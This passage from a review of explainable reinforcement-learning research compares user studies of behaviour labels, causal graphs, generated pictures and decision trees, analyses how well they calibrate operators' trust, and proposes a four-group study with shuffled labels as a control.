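The other explanations have less in common with labels. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) drew graphs of how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affect one another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) generated pictures of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) turned a trained agent into a decision tree. Röber and colleagues explained an AI that estimates house prices,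 and one version of their explanation gave ranges of values for each feature of the house.

| Study | Participants | What the comparison group saw | Similarity to behaviour labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shefin and colleagues | 270, in nine groups of 30 | A different explanation | High: some actions have a label that says what they serve |
| Furby and colleagues | 12 dermatology doctors; 104 Blackjack players | Doctors: concepts without saliency maps; players: suggested moves only | Medium: named categories, but for pictures |
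| Zhang and colleagues | 8 strategy-game experts | Earlier game states and a score for each feature's influence | Medium: named game features, but no purposes |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 | The same video and snapshots without the generated pictures | Low |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | There was no comparison group | Low |
| Röber and colleagues | 236 | No explanation, or one of two other kinds | Low |

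### Feeling that one understands

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect. *Automated Rationale Generation*, for example, studied how people perceived the sentences its network produced about the Frogger agent. A good rating of these sentences may show only that they are plausible.

The eight experts in the CausalXRL study gave the graphs for single game states average ratings of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for including enough information. The questions came from a study of causal explanations by Madumal and colleagues (2020). The experts didn't rate the explanation they used in the comparison condition, so these averages have no baseline.

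Singh and colleagues compared people who saw the generated pictures with people who saw only the video and snapshots. Those who saw the pictures were significantly more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004) and reported less mental effort.

The Blackjack study gives a reason for caution about such ratings. Furby and colleagues asked all the players to rate the explanations on ten statements, such as that the explanations had helped them understand causality. Scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.68 counts as average. Players who had an accurate model but saw only its suggested moves gave a score of 0.74, the same as some groups that also had concepts they could inspect and change. The highest score, 0.78, came from the group that saw the concepts but couldn't change them. People will apparently give a good rating to explanations they never received, perhaps because the suggestions were good.

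### Predicting what the agent will do

Predictions have right and wrong answers, so they are a better test than ratings. Shefin and colleagues asked each participant what the agent would probably do in a risky situation, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Participants answered once for an agent whose actions an adversary sometimes replaced with harmful ones, and once for the same agent with a safety mechanism.

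The study compared three explanations. The first gave numbers for the expected reward and expected risk at selected moments. The second was a graph of the whole policy. The third, the full system, combined the graph, the numbers and, where possible, the labels. The first resembles reward decomposition, which splits an agent's expected reward into parts so that people can see which part favours an action.

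| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with numbers and labels | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph seems to have helped more than the numbers. The labels could help only with the protected agents, because the unprotected ones had no safety policy to name. For the protected agents, the full system did 3.7 percentage points better than the plain graph, or 10 more correct answers out of 270. Even if all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The main text reports no significance test, and the study had no group without an explanation.

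The results differed between the three protected agents. For one agent with a separate safety policy, the paper reports 40.2% with the plain graph. This is probably a misprint, since 67.8% would fit the overall average of 73.7% and 40.2% doesn't. If we use 67.8%, the full system did 11 points better than the graph for this agent, 1 point better for the other agent with a separate safety policy, and 1 point worse for the third agent, which had learned the task and safety together and so had no labels. We would expect this pattern if the labels helped and the numbers didn't, but with 30 people in each group, an 11-point gap could still be chance.

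Participants may also have understood the graph better than they understood the agent. When Shefin and colleagues compared the graphs with the protected agents' real behaviour, the predicted action was right only 32% to 34% of the time, so someone could read a graph perfectly and still be wrong about most of the agent's actions.

In another task, participants had to say which of two agents was safer. On average, 81% chose correctly with the full system and 84% with the plain graph. They had already watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed and the protected one succeeded, so they could answer without an explanation.

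The CausalXRL study found a larger effect with far fewer people. Its eight participants, who each had more than seven years' experience of strategy games, predicted what would happen next in a game, once with the causal graph and once with the comparison explanation, on different questions. All eight were right with the graph, and four were right with the comparison explanation.

Four people were therefore right in both conditions, and the other four were right only with the graph. If the graph made no difference, each of those other four would have been equally likely to be right only without it. The chance that all four would be right in the same condition is then 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, so Zhang and colleagues are right to call the study exploratory.

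The questions also suited the graph. One example asked how the agent would respond to an enemy building heavy units, and one option was to build a barracks and then more ranged units. A causal graph can show this chain, from barracks to ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units. Reading the answer from the graph is legitimate, but a fairer test would include some questions about the agent that the graph wasn't designed to answer.

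Qian and colleagues ran an even narrower test, in which 50 people got the decision tree for a Ms. Pac-Man agent and had to work out the agent's action in four situations. The inputs were unnamed quantities such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", so a person who had never seen the game could have followed the rules just as well. The published tree also begins by checking feature 13, but none of the four published questions gives a value for it. The results appear only in charts, and they couldn't show an improvement because the study had no comparison group.

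Röber and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people while they can see it, and whether they learn from it. Participants first estimated the prices of several houses while seeing the AI's estimates. Those who also saw an explanation with ranges of values got closer to the true prices than those who saw no explanation. The researchers then removed the AI's estimates and the explanations, and asked participants to predict the AI's estimates for new houses. No group did significantly better than any other.

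An operator who sees the behaviour label "Hovering" knows that the agent is hovering now, but may be no better at predicting when it will hover next. To test this, a study must ask participants to make some predictions without the labels.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The strongest positive result comes from Singh and colleagues, who asked people to work out why an agent had failed. The agent had to make coffee in a simulated world with odd recipes, where an ingredient might be lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers deliberately made the agents brittle by training them in an unchanging layout, then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded what happened.

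All participants saw a video and four snapshots, including one from the moment the agent first went wrong. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a picture of what the agent was "expecting". The researchers had trained a network to produce this picture by running the agent's model of the world backwards, from the outcome of the correct action to the situation that should have come before it. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one in sixteen chance of being right.

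| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| A necessary object was in another place | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| A necessary object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant in every row. The overall test treats the 280 answers as independent even though each person gave four, but the separate results don't have that problem and all show a difference in the same direction. People took an average of 3.55 minutes per case with the pictures and 3.68 without, which is not a significant difference.

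A simpler aid, such as an ordinary picture of the training layout, might have worked as well. Each agent had trained in one fixed layout, so a picture of what it expected would look much the same. Comparing the two snapshots then only requires spotting the differences between them. Giving another group the ordinary picture would have shown how much the agent's own model added.

The top row of the table matters most for behaviour labels. There the agent had come to depend on an object unrelated to the recipe, much as the CoinRun agent had come to depend on the end of the level. Only one of the 33 people without pictures found the cause, compared with ten of the 37 with pictures. This was a large improvement, but most people with pictures were still wrong. Such faults are hard to see because people assume that the agent depends on what matters to the task.

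Labels may help with such faults, depending on what they describe. An operator could use the label "hovering" to find when the agent got stuck without a long search through the recording, but couldn't learn from it what the agent was missing. A label based on the agent's expected future, such as "heading for the stove", might come closer to what the pictures provided.

### Calibrated trust

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Suppose operators can either follow an agent's choice or overrule it. Without labels, they follow it 70% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. With labels, these figures rise to 85% and 70%. Trust has gone up, but the difference between the two rates, called discrimination here, has fallen from 20 to 15 percentage points.

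Now suppose that the agent is right in 800 of 1,000 decisions, and that overruling it is the correct response whenever it is wrong.

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when right | 560 | 680 |
| Followed when wrong | 100 | 140 |
| Overruled when right | 240 | 120 |
| Overruled when wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Correct responses | 660 | 740 |

The operators do better with the labels, even though they are worse at telling the agent's right decisions from its wrong ones. They were overruling a good agent too often, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right 800 times. Telling them that the agent is usually right might therefore have helped as much as the labels did.

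The labels add 15 correct responses for every 100 decisions the agent gets right and remove 20 for every 100 it gets wrong, so operators respond correctly more often with the labels only if the agent is right more than 57% of the time. In the table, the labels prevent 120 unnecessary interventions but allow 40 more harmful actions. They therefore do more harm than good if a harmful action is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, as it easily could be with a delivery robot near a road.

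The choice of measure also matters. Percentages have less room to rise near 100%, so researchers who study detection often convert them to positions on a normal curve before subtracting. On that scale, discrimination barely changes, from 0.52 without labels to 0.51 with them. By either measure, the labels made people more willing to follow the agent but no better at recognising its mistakes.

Existing studies rarely report reliance separately for right and wrong decisions. Furby and colleagues, for example, measured trust by how often doctors agreed with a model that helped them diagnose skin conditions from pictures. The model was right on 7 of the 10 pictures. The doctors could also intervene by changing the model's concepts to see how its diagnosis responded. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis 82% of the time when they didn't intervene and 66% of the time when they did. Furby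 and colleagues conclude that interventions brought trust closer to the model's 70% accuracy, and that without them the doctors seemed to trust it too much.

People can agree with the model as often as it is right and still not have calibrated trust in it. Suppose the model gets seven of the ten pictures right, and two doctors each agree with it on seven, an agreement rate of 70%. One agrees on the seven it got right and is correct on all ten. The other agrees on four it got right and all three it got wrong, and is correct on only four.

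The doctors also chose when to intervene. They may have changed the concepts mainly on pictures where they already doubted the model, which would lower agreement on those pictures regardless of the interventions' effect.

We can roughly work out the missing split from the published totals, assuming that every answer was one of two diagnoses. The twelve doctors gave 120 answers. Of these, 93 matched the model's original diagnosis and 94 were correct. The model was right for 84 of the 120 and wrong for the other 36. A doctor was correct either by agreeing with the model when it was right or by disagreeing when it was wrong, so

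agreed when right + agreed when wrong = 93

agreed when right + (36 − agreed when wrong) = 94

The solution is about 75.5 and 17.5. No whole numbers fit exactly, so one of the figures or the assumption must be slightly off. The doctors agreed with the model about 90% of the time when it was right and 49% when it was wrong. Their discrimination was about 41 points, far better than in the invented example, but much of this must come from their own knowledge of skin conditions. We can't tell whether the concepts helped, because all the doctors were given them and none diagnosed the pictures unaided.

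The Blackjack study had a group without explanations. Its results support showing people readable categories, though only modestly:

| Model | Correct moves, suggestion only | Correct moves, suggestion and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

A one-sided test across both models gave p = 0.042, so the evidence is fairly weak. Letting players change the concepts increased their agreement with the model, but it didn't significantly increase the share of correct moves. Furby and colleagues think this may be a sign of over-trust, and suspect that people follow the model when they are unsure of the right move. They also cite an earlier image-labelling study in which participants often agreed with a model whether it was right or wrong.

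Doctors who saw saliency maps were correct 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for doctors who didn't, but with only twelve doctors this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09).

Röber and colleagues measured trust by letting people choose between the AI's estimate and their own. They argue that this is more dependable than asking people how much they trust an AI, because people misread rating scales and answer them inconsistently. Participants shown ranges of values chose the AI significantly more often than those shown no explanation, although they had been no better at predicting its estimates. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, because most people in every group then chose the AI.

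The extra reliance was probably useful, because people's own estimates tended to be further from the true price than the AI's. But the reported results don't show whether the explanations led people to choose the AI's estimate for the houses it had valued well. An explanation that made people trust the AI equally for every house would have had much the same effect.

The coffee study also found higher trust with explanations (p ≈ 0.03), but this result is hard to interpret. Participants had watched the agent go wrong in all four cases, so it isn't obvious that they should have trusted it more. One of the statements they rated was "I am wary of the tool", and some may have thought "the tool" meant the error report rather than the agent.

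Qian and colleagues describe a "trust calibration" task in which people only rate their trust from 1 to 5. Measuring calibration requires comparing people's trust with how often the agent is right.

These studies don't establish whether explanations slow experts down. Singh et al. and Röber et al. found no significant difference in time, but their participants were members of the public. The studies of doctors and strategy-game experts don't compare decision times. An extra label on the screen is more likely to hinder experts, because they may already recognise the situation.

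### A study that could settle the question

A direct test of behaviour labels would need four groups, all watching the same recordings of the same agents:

- One group sees the true labels, which the researchers have already checked for faithfulness.
- Another sees shuffled labels. These come from a different episode by the same agent, so they change at a natural rate and appear in the usual proportions, but they don't match what is happening on the screen.
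- A third group sees an explanation that somebody produced after training, such as a policy graph or a saliency map for the actor.
- The last group sees no explanation.

The shuffled labels are the most important comparison. If they raise trust as much as the true ones, people are responding to the presence of labels rather than their content. The comparison works only if the categories are fairly evenly spread. In World 1 of the Mario experiments, where "Breakout" dominates, about two thirds of the shuffled labels would match the true ones by chance.

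The agents need faults that the researchers know about in advance. One good choice is a CoinRun agent that runs for the end of the level, paired with a version without the fault, the agent that trained with the coin sometimes moved. Another agent could depend on an irrelevant object, as in the hardest coffee case, and another could get stuck at a certain kind of obstacle. Some agents should have no planted fault, so that participants can't do well just by distrusting every agent.

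The study could run as follows:

1. Tell every group how often each agent succeeds. This prevents the labels from gaining an advantage merely by reassuring people that the agent is competent.
2. Let participants watch each agent for long enough to learn its habits. Furby and colleagues found that people needed several interactions to understand how a model reached its decisions.
3. Stop a recording and ask what the agent will do next. Include changed levels, such as ones with the coin in a new place, and hide the explanation for half of the questions to see what people have learned.
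4. Show a failure and ask participants to choose its cause from a list that includes "no fault, just bad luck".
5. Show the agent about to act, and ask whether to let it continue or take over. Participants answer once before they see the explanation and once after, so that the researchers can separate its effect from the participant's own judgement. The group without an explanation sees the clip again instead. The agent should be right in half of these cases.
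6. Collect ratings of understanding and trust at the end, so that answering them doesn't affect the other tasks.

Participants should earn a bonus for correct answers, as they did in the xSRL study. The researchers should also record how long each decision takes.

Before collecting any data, researchers should publish the main outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. With this many measures, at least one will probably favour the labels by chance. A sensible main outcome is discrimination in the final answers to step 5, compared between the group given true labels and the group given shuffled ones.

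A rough calculation gives the number of people needed. Suppose each participant makes 40 decisions in step 5, and the agent is right in 20 of them. If people follow it 70% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, the limited number of decisions alone gives each person's discrimination score a standard deviation of about 15 points. If people's real ability also varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the total is

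√(15² + 15²) ≈ 21 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about 72 people per group, or 288 across all four groups. Detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many. These sample sizes depend on a guess about how much scores vary between people, which a small pilot study should replace with a measurement.

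The possible results would lead a developer to different decisions:

| Result | What the developer should conclude |
|---|---|
| True and shuffled labels raise reliance equally, whether the agent is right or wrong | The labels persuade people without informing them |
| True labels improve fault-finding, but shuffled ones don't | People can use the information in the labels |
| True labels do no better than the explanation produced after training | People's understanding is no reason to build in the module |
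| Ratings rise but discrimination doesn't | The labels shouldn't be presented as a safety feature |

If the labels help members of the public, the researchers should repeat the study with people who operate such agents for a living. Operators may gain less from labels, and a delay of even a second could matter to them.

A developer who can't run the full study could start with the fault-finding task and two groups, one seeing true labels and the other shuffled labels. If the labels worked as well as the pictures did in the coffee study, which raised correct answers to a single question from 27% to 65%, about 25 people per group would be enough. If they raised correct answers only from 45% to 65%, the developer would need about 95 per group.
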